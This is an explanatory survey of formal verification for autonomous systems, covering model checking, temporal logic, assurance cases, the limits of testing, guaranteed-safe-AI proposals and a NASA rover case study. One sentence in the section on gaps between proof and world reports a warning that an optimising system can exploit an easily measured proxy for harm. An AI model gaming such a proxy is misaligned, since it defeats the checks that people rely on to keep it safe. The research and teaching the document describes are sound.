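# Formal verification and assurance of autonomous systems: toolchains, standards and limits

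## Formal verification, toolchains and assurance cases: the basic ideas

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model or program meets a formal specification, a precise statement of what a system must do or must never do. Engineers have applied it to communication protocols, air traffic control and wheel brakes. Autonomous systems are harder to verify. An autonomous system is a machine whose software chooses actions in the physical world without a human deciding each one, such as a driverless train, a pilotless aircraft or a rover that inspects a nuclear waste store. The boundary is not sharp. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that plans its own path while a remote controller sets the overall goal of the movement.

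No single method suits every part of such a machine, so engineers link several tools into a toolchain, in which one tool's output serves as input or supporting evidence for another. The results can then go into an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system has a stated property in a stated setting. An assurance case for safety is usually called a safety case.

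### The parts of the machine

Most autonomous systems have the same broad parts. Sensing turns signals from cameras, lasers or radiation counters into an estimate of the surroundings. Decision making picks what to do next, and planning works out how to do it, such as which route to take. Control turns the plan into commands for motors and brakes many times a second, and the hardware carries them out.

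Engineers can specify what some of these parts should do more precisely than others. Sensing often relies on a learned component, usually a neural network trained on data. Nobody can define in logic which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, so engineers mostly test such a component on examples. They can sometimes prove narrower properties, such as that tiny changes to an image leave its label unchanged. Rule-based decision software is much easier to verify because a tool can often check all its choices. For this reason, Luckcuck (2020) argues in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* that designers should keep high-level decisions in rule-based software and confine learning to jobs such as vision. A planner may have to work on maps of any size, so a general proof suits it better than a search. Control software acts on continuous physical processes, so analysing it requires differential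 equations. Hardware wears out, and engineers need physical tests to measure that wear.

In *Modular Verification of Autonomous Space Robotics*, Farrell, Cardoso and colleagues (2019) matched verification methods to the four parts of a planetary rover. They judged testing, simulation and formal methods all suitable for the planner and for the agent that chooses among its plans. They judged only testing and simulation suitable for the hardware interface, and only testing for the vision system. This made nine matches out of a possible twelve, which they call a confidence measure of 75%. The matching is more useful than the score, which counts kinds of check but ignores their results and how much harm each part could do.

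*A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2022) describes a later study, which used a different method to check each of four parts of a simulated rover that visits 12 points in a nuclear waste store. The researchers reviewed the localisation code by eye, because their simulator produced no sensor noise and a simulated test would have been of little use. They ran a model checker on the decision software and proved the radiation-sensor software correct by hand. For navigation they ran 47 simulated trips, in which the rover stopped on average 21.4 cm from its target. They judged the requirement met because this average was within their tolerance of 25 cm. The worst trip ended 43 cm away, so it would have been impossible to prove that the rover always stops within 25 cm.

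### Specification, model and proof

The radiation sensor on the same rover is simple enough to illustrate the basic terms. Its specification classifies readings as green from 0 to below 120, orange from 120 to below 250, and red at 250 or more. The program consists of two nested if-statements. To prove the green band correct, Luckcuck and colleagues assume the reading is below 120 and work through the program, noting what must be true at each line. Under that assumption, the orange and red branches are unreachable, so the output is green. The proof covers every reading below 120, rather than the single reading a test would check.

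Larger systems usually need a model first, a mathematical description of the system or its surroundings that leaves out some detail. For example, the team identified the 12 points by number instead of by map coordinates because their model checker's property language handles decimal numbers poorly. A model's state is the current values of all its variables, and its behaviour is the set of paths it can take through these states. A path that breaks the specification is a counterexample. Engineers value counterexamples because they can follow one step by step to the fault.

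A verifier is sound if it never reports a false statement as proved. A sound verifier can still run out of time or raise an alarm about an error that cannot occur. False alarms waste work, but a missed error is worse because it leads to what Fisher and colleagues call "fallacious trust in the software". Soundness concerns only the tool's reasoning, and even a sound proof holds only as far as the assumptions in its model do.

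### Four families of formal methods

A model checker automatically searches every state that a model can reach, and either confirms that the model meets its specification or returns a counterexample. The number of states multiplies with every added variable, which limits the size of the models it can check. Ten on-off switches have 1,024 possible combinations of settings, and thirty have more than a billion. Some model checkers work directly on program code. Luckcuck describes how Webster and colleagues used one to check that the software flying a pilotless aircraft obeys the UK Civil Aviation Authority's Rules of the Air, which they had formalised.

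Theorem proving starts with a theorem about the system, along with the definitions and axioms it needs, and produces a logical proof that a computer checks step by step. Such a proof can cover infinitely many states. Mitsch and colleagues, another of Luckcuck's examples, proved that a ground rover does not collide with fixed or moving obstacles, and their tool automated 85% of the proof steps. The remaining steps need a specialist. If the theorem is false, the proof usually gets stuck without producing a counterexample, and the specialist has to work out what went wrong.

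Static analysis examines the text of a program without running it and lists possible defects, such as a variable that the program reads before setting. The tools are fast and need little training to use, but they have no access to the programmer's intentions, so an analyser can flag a bad memory access and still miss a function that does the wrong job. Some analysers are sound for particular kinds of defect, meaning that they miss no defects of those kinds, while others give up soundness to reduce false alarms.

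Runtime monitoring checks the stream of events from a running system against a specification and reports when a stated property or assumption fails. A monitor checks only the current run, but it does so in the real world, where the assumptions behind a design-time proof may be wrong. In one of Luckcuck's examples, a model checker shows that a vehicle always keeps a safe distance from others in a modelled environment. A monitor then watches the actual surroundings, and the vehicle goes into a safe stop if they depart from the model. Detection can come too late, and Fisher and colleagues consider monitoring unsuitable for critical properties that must not fail even once.

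Testing and simulation only sample a system's behaviour, so they cannot show that a fault is absent and are not formal methods. But they can exercise the finished software, whereas many proofs are about a model of it.

Toolchains vary in how tightly they connect these parts. VANDA, the tool that Luckcuck and colleagues built for their rover work, reads a component's contract (what it assumes of its inputs and what it then guarantees) and automatically generates a runtime monitor. To use the same contract with the model checker, people rewrote each guarantee by hand in the checker's own language. In *New Opportunities for Integrated Formal Methods*, Gleirscher, Foster and Woodcock (2018) use the term "integrated formal methods" for a tighter connection, in which several methods are coordinated and their languages have linked formal meanings. They say the main techniques in robotics lack such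 links. When people translate by hand, a translation error can remain even if every tool is sound.

### A requirement in temporal logic

Specifications for a machine that runs continuously have to cover order and timing. Temporal logic extends ordinary logic with operators for this purpose. The operator □ means "at every moment from now on", and ◇ means "now or at some later moment". Take the requirement that a detected obstacle is always followed by braking within one second. A first attempt, in the widely used linear temporal logic, is:

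□(obstacle → ◇ brake)

At every moment, if the system detects an obstacle, it brakes then or later. The deadline has gone missing, and a vehicle that brakes an hour after detection satisfies the formula. Metric temporal logic adds time limits to the operators:

□(obstacle → ◇≤1 brake)

Now, for every moment t at which "obstacle" is true, "brake" must be true at some moment between t and t + 1 seconds. *Verification of Quantitative Temporal Properties in RealTime-DEVS* (2024) uses the same pattern for a motion detector that must set off an alarm within ten seconds. With the deadline, a runtime monitor can report a breach as soon as a second has passed without braking, but it could never report a breach of the first formula, because the braking might still come.

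Writing the formula also forces the designer to make choices that the English sentence hides. If the sensor flickers and reports an obstacle for 0.01 seconds, the original formula requires braking. A designer who wants to ignore anything shorter than 0.2 seconds could write □(□≤0.2 obstacle → ◇≤1.2 brake), which requires braking only if the detection lasts 0.2 seconds, but allows up to 1.2 seconds from the first sighting. The logic can't determine whether the extra 0.2 seconds is acceptable, because that depends on the vehicle's speed.

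Engineers do not have to write the symbols themselves. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) builds on Kapture, a tool that supplies sentence templates. The template for timed responses has blanks for a trigger, a time limit and a required condition. In this example, the engineer would fill in the obstacle, one second and braking.

### Verification and validation

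The braking formula is still a rather poor safety requirement. A millisecond tap on the brakes satisfies it, and so does a vehicle with a failed sensor, which never detects an obstacle and so never has to brake. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that the specification is the right one. Luckcuck repeats the software engineer Barry Boehm's informal version: "Am I building the product right?" for verification, and "Am I building the right product?" for validation.

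The waste-store rover illustrates the difference. One guarantee was that the rover would inspect any uninspected point it reached. The team's first formula required only that an inspection follow eventually, and the recorded action did not include the point's number, so a rover that skipped point 4 would have satisfied the formula by inspecting point 5. The team noticed this and checked a second version based on the software's record of inspected points. The paper still contains a smaller error. One formula states that a radiation reading is zero or more, but the English gloss beside it gives zero or less. A prover works from the formula and a human reviewer may well read only the gloss, so validation has to include comparing the two.

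Missing requirements are harder to find than mistakes in written ones. Fisher and colleagues observe that an air traffic system could avoid all conflicts by grounding every aircraft, unless the specification also sets a minimum level of traffic. They add that no rule tells a human pilot to keep checking that the aircraft has both wings, because any pilot would notice. Software that replaces the pilot lacks this common sense, so someone has to think of the requirement in advance.

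### The assurance case and its notation

A correct proof of a well-chosen property covers only part of what a regulator wants to know. An assurance case connects it to the other parts. Assurance cases are often drawn in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Assurance Case Working Group of the British Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), now defines the notation. A goal, drawn as a rectangle, is a claim. A strategy, drawn as a parallelogram, describes the reasoning that connects a goal to its subgoals. A solution, drawn as a circle, is a reference to evidence. A context limits the setting in which a claim applies, an assumption is a statement that the argument deliberately leaves unsupported, and a justification explains why a claim or strategy is acceptable.

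For a warehouse robot with the braking requirement above, a small and invented GSN argument might run as follows:

- Goal 1: The robot is acceptably safe from collisions with people.
  - Context: One warehouse with a dry, level floor and a top speed of 1.5 metres per second.
  - Strategy: Argument over the two steps that prevent a collision, detection and braking.
    - Assumption: Braking that starts within one second of detection stops the robot before contact.
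    - Goal 2: The sensing software detects every person in the robot's path at least four metres ahead.
      - Evidence: Report on detection tests in the warehouse.
    - Goal 3: A detected obstacle is always followed by braking within one second.
      - Evidence: Model-checking result for the braking software.

In the diagram, solid-headed arrows run from each goal down to whatever supports it, and hollow-headed arrows lead to contexts and assumptions. Loops are not allowed, so no goal can end up supporting itself.

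Formal results usually enter an assurance case as evidence at the bottom, as the model-checking result does here. The tool's output supports Goal 3, and people supply the reasoning from there to Goal 1. A critical reader would probably question the assumption and Goal 2 first. The assumption covers all the physics of stopping, and would be better as a third subgoal supported by brake tests. Goal 2 contains the word "every", and no finite set of tests can establish a universal claim. Goal 3 has the strongest support of the three, although the reader may still ask how closely the model matches the robot, and an authority may ask for tool qualification, meaning grounds for relying on the model checker's output without repeating its work. Drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true, as the standard plainly states, but it does let a reader see which step to challenge.

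Gleirscher and colleagues cite the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who distinguished three sources of knowledge about whether a system is dependable: observation, authority and deduction. The example uses all three. The detection tests are observation, the model-checking result is deduction, and until someone tests the brakes, the assumption rests on the authority of whoever wrote it down.

Evidence on how well toolchains support such arguments comes from theory, case studies, benchmark tests, and records of how verified systems have performed in service and under attack. Studies of assurance cases help show whether the arguments are persuasive, the texts of standards help show whether regulators accept them, and surveys of engineers help explain why so few projects attempt them.

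## What a proof about an autonomous system establishes, in theory

### The limits of testing

Suppose a vehicle's software fails at a constant but unknown rate of λ failures per hour. The chance of running it for n hours without a failure is e^(−λn), which is about 5% when λ equals 3/n. After n failure-free hours, engineers can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3/n. After a thousand such hours, for example, they can claim a rate below three failures per thousand hours. Designers of aircraft systems often aim for no more than one failure per billion hours. To claim that rate with the same confidence, they would need about three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years of running a single machine.

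Butler and Finelli of NASA looked for ways around this arithmetic in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) and found none that would help a flight computer. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, testers who shortened the wait by running 10,000 copies at once would still expect to wait 114 years for the first failure. Extrapolating from debugging doesn't avoid the long wait either. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on any given input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed its first six bugs. Butler and Finelli extended that trend and calculated that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, the last of which would take 340,000 years of testing to find.

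Engineers can also ask separate teams to write several versions of a program and take a majority vote of their outputs. If three versions run once a second, each fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, the combined system fails about once in 93 million hours. This estimate depends on independence, but when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. If two versions share an error that appears once in ten million hours, a century of testing will probably miss it.

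Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and respond quickly. If a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time drops to 16 days. The exception doesn't cover flight controllers, which get ten or more inputs a second.

The 3/n formula also assumes that conditions in service match those of the test. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, point out that human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous vehicles as they get used to them, which would undermine an earlier test result. They also suggest that after a million safe miles the failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but that bound holds at only about 63% confidence. The bound at 95% confidence is three per million miles.

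A proof does not depend on hours of testing because it covers every behaviour of a model at once, but it does not give a failure rate. If the proof is correct, failures come from its assumptions, and it contains no information about how often those are wrong. Butler and Finelli accept this, writing that no experiment could show whether formal verification or voting produces the better ultrareliable system, so the choice must rest on "extrapolation or nonexperimental reasoning". Ordinary software further complicates the case for proof. The computer scientist Tony Hoare asked how software became so reliable without it and, as Gleirscher and colleagues report, credited better programming languages and compilers, defensive programming, inspection and testing.

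One way to get from a proof to a probability of failure is to estimate how likely the software is to be perfect, meaning free of any fault with respect to its requirements. Rushby (2010) reasons in *What Does V&V Achieve?* that because perfect software never fails, the chance of failure cannot exceed the chance of imperfection. A proof is a good reason to put the chance of imperfection low, but how low is a matter of judgement, and a figure of one in a billion seems hard to defend.

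The probability that a system has no faults is more useful for a machine with two channels, such as a complicated driving system backed up by a simple emergency brake. Rushby shows in *Verification & Assurance* that engineers can bound the chance of both channels failing by multiplying the first channel's failure probability by the probability that the second has any fault. They cannot multiply the two failure rates, because a situation that defeats one channel is probably hard for the other too. If the driving system fails on one demand in a thousand, and an assessor puts the chance of any fault in the brake at one in a hundred, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most one in 100,000.

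### The conditional form of a proof

Every result in formal verification has the form "if the assumptions A hold, the model M satisfies the property P". Suppose a vehicle is moving at 10 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. Its software takes up to 0.5 seconds to react, during which the vehicle covers up to 5 metres. The brakes then slow it by at least 5 m/s². Braking distance under constant deceleration is v²/2a, here at most 100/10 = 10 metres, so the vehicle needs at most 15 metres to stop.

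The model M consists of the equations of motion and a rule that the controller brakes as soon as the sensing software reports an obstacle. The property P is that the vehicle never passes the point where the obstacle stands. The assumptions A are that speed, reaction time and braking stay within their limits, that the obstacle is stationary, and that the software reports it from at least 15 metres away. Given A, the arithmetic above is enough to prove that M satisfies P. The proof also covers any lower speed or stronger braking, since either shortens the stopping distance.

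If fog cuts the sensing range to 12 metres, one of the assumptions is false and the theorem, though still true, no longer applies. This does not imply a crash. The vehicle stops in time if the brakes achieve 7.2 m/s², but hits the obstacle at about 5.5 m/s if they achieve only 5 m/s². The engineers could prove a different theorem for a controller that slows to 8.7 m/s in fog. At that speed the vehicle needs just under 12 metres to stop, so the controller is safe provided a runtime monitor detects the fog.

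### Proofs about combined components

The 15-metre range is an assumption for the controller and a guarantee for the sensing software. Assume-guarantee reasoning uses such pairs to build a proof about a whole system from separate proofs about its parts. For two components, the basic rule is:

- Component 1 guarantees G if A holds.
- Component 2 guarantees A, whatever component 1 does.
- Therefore the two components together guarantee G.

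Neither proof has to consider the internal states of both components, so each is much smaller. But some components, such as an image classifier, have no formal specification to serve as A. Dalrymple and colleagues describe work by Seshia and colleagues on inferring the missing contracts from a property of the whole system. The braking calculation is a small example, since it gives the sensing team a target of 15 metres.

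The rule needs more care when each component depends on the other. Suppose motion blur limits the camera, so it detects obstacles at 15 metres only while the vehicle stays at or below 10 m/s. Suppose also that the controller takes the speed limit from road signs in the camera image, so it keeps to 10 m/s only while the camera works. If both contracts refer to the same instant, a vehicle doing 14 m/s with a blurred camera satisfies both, because each contract's assumption is false.

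Two components can safely rely on each other's guarantees when each guarantee reaches one step further in time than the assumption behind it. If both guarantees hold at step 0, and each component meets its guarantee at step k + 1 provided the other has met its own at every step up to k, then both guarantees hold at every step by induction. This argument works for properties that fail at a definite moment, such as a speed limit, but not for requirements that something eventually happens. For example, if two vehicles at a junction each have a contract to move eventually if the other eventually moves, both can stand still forever without breaking either contract.

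### Five gaps between proof and world

A proof can part from the world in five places, and the braking vehicle could run into any of them.

The specification may be wrong. For example, a vehicle that brakes hard at every shadow satisfies the specified property P, but the car behind may hit it. Traffic law and safety standards cover many such cases, but Fisher and colleagues note that engineers cannot yet turn written standards into formal specifications that tools can check. Optimisation makes the problem worse. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that an easily measured proxy for harm may track actual harm well in ordinary conditions but stop doing so once a system takes the proxy into account in its planning.

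A proof may rely on a false assumption about the surroundings. The vehicle takes 2.5 seconds to stop, and a pedestrian walking towards it at 1.5 m/s covers 3.75 metres in that time. On a wet road that limits braking to 3 m/s², the vehicle's stopping distance rises from 15 metres to nearly 22.

The model may differ from the code. For example, models often use exact real numbers, whereas computers round. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, adding up ten copies of 0.1 gives slightly less than 1, so a timer that adds 0.1 every tenth of a second until the total reaches 1 goes off one step late. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that treating a network's rounded numbers as real numbers makes any conclusion irrelevant. That is too strong if the proof bounds the rounding error, but a proof that ignores rounding can miss errors like the timer's.

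A proof about a program assumes that memory returns what the program stored there. If the hardware violates that assumption, the code may behave differently from what was proved. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

Finally, the verifier may have a bug and accept an invalid proof. This gap is the easiest to narrow, because finding a proof is much harder than checking one. A large, untrusted tool can search for the proof, and a small checker can then verify it. Dalrymple and colleagues say the checker can be as short as a few hundred lines of code.

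### Limits of computation

Even a model that matches the system exactly may have too many states to check. One vehicle on a grid of 20 by 20 squares, facing in one of four directions, has 1,600 possible states. Two vehicles have 2.56 million, three have about 4.1 billion and four have about 6.6 trillion. A model checker that examines a million states a second would take a little over an hour to check three vehicles and 76 days to check four. Engineers usually respond to this growth, known as state explosion, by leaving detail out of the model, which can widen the gap between the model and the code.

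Continuous motion creates a harder limit. The braking vehicle is a hybrid system, which combines discrete decisions (drive or brake) with continuous motion. Whether a hybrid system can reach a bad state is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can answer correctly for every such system, however long it runs. This is because an ideal continuous quantity has unlimited precision and can therefore store a whole number of any size. Let x = 1/2ⁿ represent the number n. Halving x adds one to n, doubling x subtracts one, and x equals 1 exactly when n is zero. A hybrid system with two such quantities and enough discrete modes can simulate any computer program, and Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program will halt.

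Undecidability means that any sound tool will run forever or stop without an answer on some systems, but it does not rule out a proof about a particular vehicle, as the braking example shows. Many tools calculate a set of states guaranteed to include every reachable one. If the set contains no collision, the vehicle is safe, but a collision in the set may be a false alarm because the set can also include unreachable states.

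Checking a neural network is decidable but can be very slow. Many networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once a verifier fixes which units output zero, the network becomes a linear formula that is easy to check. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Better methods can skip most activation patterns on many networks, but probably not on all. Deciding whether some input in a given range makes a ReLU network violate a simple numerical property is NP-complete. Small groups of ReLUs can imitate logic gates, so a method that was fast on every network, with a running time that grew only as a fixed power of the problem's size, would also be fast on thousands of other hard problems in logic and scheduling. Nobody has found such a method. NP-completeness describes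 the worst case and doesn't determine how well verifiers do on the networks engineers build. Hatfield-Dodds judged in 2024 that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, was far too large for formal tools.

### Fetzer's objection

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that nobody can prove a program running on a physical machine correct. Computer scientists had already been arguing about proof for almost a decade, in an exchange that Gleirscher and colleagues summarise. De Millo and colleagues held that proof is a social process in which mathematicians come to trust an argument by reading and discussing it. They argued that long, unreadable machine output cannot go through this process. Edsger Dijkstra answered that proof should rely more on formal steps and less on personal trust. Peter Naur held that how an argument is organised matters more than how formal it is.

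Fetzer doubted that a proof about a model of a program gives any knowledge of how dependable the running program will be. Mathematicians reason about a program as an abstract object, and theorems about it follow from definitions. But a running program is a physical process, and claims about physical processes rest on observation, which can support them well but cannot prove them. This objection would stand even if every proof were short and every verifier perfect.

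One reply accepts that a proof is about a model but holds that it can still support conclusions about the machine, as calculations do for a bridge. Engineers calculate the load on an idealised beam, test the steel, and learn something about the real bridge from the two together. Similarly, a proof combined with good evidence that its assumptions hold and that the model matches the machine is good evidence that the machine has the property. Engineers can also prove the compiler correct, and then the processor design. Each such proof replaces one assumption with one about a lower level of the system, though the last step, from a design to a particular piece of silicon, always depends on inspection and testing.

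Fetzer's point is therefore a strong objection to calling a deployed system "proved correct" without qualification, but a weak one to the conditional claim. Daylight, whom Gleirscher and colleagues also cite, similarly concluded after a discussion with Hoare that the formal and empirical perspectives complement each other.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend the conditional claim much further than engineers have taken it. Their proposal, "guaranteed safe AI", requires a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how a system's outputs affect its surroundings, and the specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that other people can check. They grade verifiers from 0 to 10, with ordinary testing near the bottom, and count only levels 8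 to 10 as strong guarantees. At level 8, the lowest of these, the tester knows how much of the state space is still unchecked after a given time.

For an autonomous vehicle, the specification would be a "rulebook" that ranks driving rules by priority. The world model would cover the road, the weather, other road users and the vehicle's own parts. Monitors would check for broken assumptions, and if they found one, a backup system would follow a smaller set of core safety rules.

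Hatfield-Dodds objects that the proposal only moves the problem to the world model, because somebody still has to show that the model matches the world. He would rather analyse the threats directly. As an example, he cites a related proposal by Tegmark and Omohundro to require DNA synthesis machines to verify that their products are safe for humans. He says this would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Others point to the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers verified its onboard software but did not prove anything about the landing.

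Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is fair, but making beliefs explicit doesn't make them more accurate. They also say the guarantee can allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy with a safety proof for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

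The formula is correct, but for a vehicle it gives a weak guarantee unless ε is extremely small. A controller that acts ten times a second takes 36,000 steps an hour. With ε at one in a million, the guarantee for one hour is only about 96%. A target of one failure per billion hours requires ε below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, and confirming that by testing would take about three billion hours without an error, the same figure that ruled out testing in the first place.

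So the model's accuracy would have to rest on something other than statistics. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by one of the proposal's co-authors, recommends a deliberately vague model. Such a model might state only that a temperature stays below 50, or that the brakes achieve at least 5 m/s², which can be true without being exact. But a vaguer model requires the system to be more cautious. If the model allows a pedestrian to step out from behind any parked car at any moment, no moving vehicle is provably safe on a street with parked cars. The designers then have to exclude some pedestrian behavior, which adds another assumption that may be false. The reply also cites a table-tennis robot as a case where a simplified model works well, but acknowledges that this model has no certified error bound.

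A more practical suggestion in the same reply is to prove only that a simple backup controller could still bring the system to safety. The advanced controller stays in charge only while a verifier can show this a few steps ahead. This approach suits a warehouse robot, which can stop almost anywhere, better than an aircraft, and it would not help with harm that takes months to appear.

The critics also doubted that AI would make modelling and proving easier soon enough to matter. Progress in proving has since supported the proposal. Tegmark reports in *Provably Safe AI* that the success rate of automatic verification rose from 68% to 96% in one year. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme along these lines called Safeguarded AI. In November 2025, ARIA cancelled a planned phase of machine-learning research. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded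 AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then its director, expected general-purpose AI models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway.

Making proofs easier to produce does not settle Hatfield-Dodds's objection. Ammann (2026) writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan, that as proving scales up, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people must then audit carefully. Anyone who receives a proof also needs a reason to believe that it is about the system in front of them. The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity, where much of the relevant world is itself software.

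AI systems can write world models too, but early results are mixed. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) had five language models turn descriptions of nine simple games into formal models, with the language models' reasoning mode switched off. Of the 135 formal models produced, 134 ran and were internally consistent, but only 28 exactly matched the structure of the reference model. Some of the mismatches may be harmless, since two good models can divide the same situation into different states. But the most common error was adding structure that was not in the reference, which a verifier would treat as real. The researchers could measure the mismatch because they had written a reference model for each game, but no one has such a model for a city street.

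## A worked case study: four tools and one assurance case for an inspection rover

*Integrating Formal Verification and Assurance*, by Bourbouh, Farrell and colleagues (2021), shows in detail how proofs from different tools can support one safety argument. Its example is an invented rover that inspects a grid of cells. The rover visits every cell that is hotter than expected, avoids obstacles and recharges when necessary. The team, from NASA's Ames Research Center, Maynooth University and the University of Manchester, modelled the rover but did not build it. The study was still probably the most complete published example at the time, because it follows requirements from the first list of hazards through to an assurance case.

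The team used four tools. AdvoCATE (the Assurance Case Automation Toolset) holds a hazard log and an assurance case in GSN. FRET (the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool) turns requirements in restricted English into temporal logic. CoCoSim translates a design in Simulink, a block-diagram language common among control engineers, into the programming language Lustre for the model checker Kind 2. Event-B is a modelling language based on set theory, in which engineers prove properties of a simple model and then add detail in steps.

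Researchers who combine formal methods often write translators between the tools' languages. Some translators are too hard to write, and anyone who relies on one in a safety argument has to show that it is correct. Bourbouh and colleagues kept an existing translator from FRET to CoCoSim, but otherwise they used the assurance case to connect the tools' results. In it, they had to give reasons for believing that results from separate models all applied to the same rover.

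### From hazards to a new design

In the first design, a vision component finds obstacles and an infrared component finds hot cells. A goal reasoning agent picks the hottest cell as the next destination, unless the battery is low. A planner computes routes that avoid the obstacles, and a second agent picks the shortest. An interface then turns the route into commands for the hardware.

The team's safety expert did a failure mode and effects analysis, a method for identifying how each function could fail and what the consequences would be. The resulting log listed 25 hazards. The two at the top were losing the rover and finishing the inspection before visiting every hot spot. Causes of losing the rover included running out of battery and hitting an obstacle.

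AdvoCATE uses the log to draw a "bow tie" diagram for each hazard, with causes on the left, consequences on the right and barriers in between. The team planned three barriers against running out of battery. First, they would formally analyse the navigation system and battery controller. Second, they would fix the charging station's position in advance, so that the rover could always calculate whether it had enough charge to reach it. Third, the rover would abandon its trip and return if it used charge faster than assumed. This last barrier needs a margin of spare charge, since a rover that detects the problem late may have too little left to get back.

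These barriers changed the design. The rover now computes two routes before each trip, one to the next hot spot and one from there to the charger. If it lacks the charge for both, the interface sets a "recharge" flag and the rover heads for the charger instead. The team also added a component to check that the start, the charger, the obstacles and the hot spots all occupy different cells.

Suppose each move uses one unit of charge and the rover has ten units. A hot spot is four moves away, and the charger is five moves beyond it. The full trip needs nine units, so the rover goes to the hot spot and arrives with six. The next hot spot is three moves away and six from the charger, so that trip would also need nine units. The rover has too little charge for it, so it goes to the charger instead and arrives with one unit left. It never gets stranded because it heads for a hot spot only if it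 has enough charge to get there and then reach the charger.

### From an English sentence to a contract

The team wrote three requirements for the whole system. The rover shall not run out of battery (R1), shall not collide with an obstacle (R2), and shall visit all reachable hot spots (R3). They broke these down into requirements for individual components, which brought the total to 28. A companion NASA memorandum, *Integration and evaluation of the AdvoCATE, FRET, CoCoSim, and Event-B tools* (Bourbouh and colleagues, 2020), contains the full list.

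A FRET sentence has fixed slots. The writer must name a component and a response, and can add a mode of operation, a triggering condition and a timing. The battery requirement needs only a timing:

Navigation shall always satisfy battery > 0

FRET translates this into the formula H(battery > 0), where H means "at every moment so far". The team used operators that look back in time because the tools for Lustre accept only those. Nothing is lost here, since a statement that is true of the past at every step is true of the whole run. FRET then generates a contract for the Simulink design, in which the requirement becomes a single line:

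guarantee (battery > 0)

This line omits the H because Kind 2 already checks a guarantee at every step. The published listing mislabels the line R1.2, which belongs to another requirement. The error does not affect the proof, but engineers use such labels to trace a result back to its hazard.

The real R1.2 is harder to formalise. In English, it requires the rover to select the charging station as its next destination "whenever the recharge flag is set to true". The FRET version begins "if recharge", and in FRET "if" refers to the moment when a condition becomes true. The formula therefore requires the charger as the goal only at the step when the flag becomes true, so a rover that changed its goal one step later, with the flag still true, would satisfy it. The team's code for the agent is stricter and keeps the charger as the goal for as long as the flag is true. Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues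 (2025) added a separate keyword, "whenever", to FRET for this stronger reading in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*.

Seven of the 28 requirements needed quantifiers, the logical terms for "every" and "some". For example, defining the hottest unvisited cell requires comparing it with every other unvisited cell. FRET had no quantifiers, so the team wrote placeholders in the FRET sentences, then replaced them, partly by hand, with quantifiers in the contracts.

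### Checking the battery and the hot spots

Most of the proof work on R1 was compositional. Kind 2 assumed the components' contracts and checked that together they imply the whole system's contract. For the battery, it needed only two components, the interface and the battery monitor, and finished in under 20 seconds. A poster by Bourbouh and colleagues reports times of 0.5 seconds for a grid of nine cells, 2.4 seconds for 16 and 4.3 seconds for 25.

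Kind 2 represents a program as a set of starting states and a rule for moving from one state to the next, as *Teaching Synchronous Dataflow Modelling with Learn-Heptagon* (2026) explains. The simplest proof is by induction, which requires that the property holds at the start and that every step from a state with the property leads to another such state. In the invented example above, "battery > 0" fails the second condition, because a rover with one unit left satisfies the property but uses up that unit on its next move. The rover keeps a reserve, so it never reaches this state mid-trip, but the induction still has to cover it.

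The remedy is to prove a stronger property, for example that the charge always exceeds what the rover needs to finish its trip and reach the charger. Kind 2 can find some such properties automatically.

It was much harder to prove that the rover visits every hot spot. The reasoning agent sends plans to the interface, which reports back when the rover arrives, so Kind 2 had to follow this loop through many steps. The contracts also contained quantifiers and lists of cells. Bourbouh and colleagues report that the proof took minutes on a 3×3 grid and hours on a 4×4 grid, and was unfinished after several days on larger grids. The poster gives 9.08 hours for the 4×4 grid and 0.487 seconds for the 3×3 grid, but the 3×3 figure is the same as the one beside it for the battery, so it is probably a copying error.

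State explosion limited the proof to rovers on very small grids. The record of visited cells alone can take 65,536 values on a 4×4 grid and about 33.6 million on a 5×5 grid. To extend the proof to a warehouse floor, someone would have to show that larger grids introduce no new kind of behaviour, and the study doesn't include such an argument.

### Collisions and the missing vision model

The team could not prove that the rover never collides with an obstacle, because that requirement depends on both the vision component and the planner, and the vision component had no CoCoSim model. They also blame the complexity of the specification. They used Event-B to prove a narrower property, that the planner never produces a route through a known obstacle.

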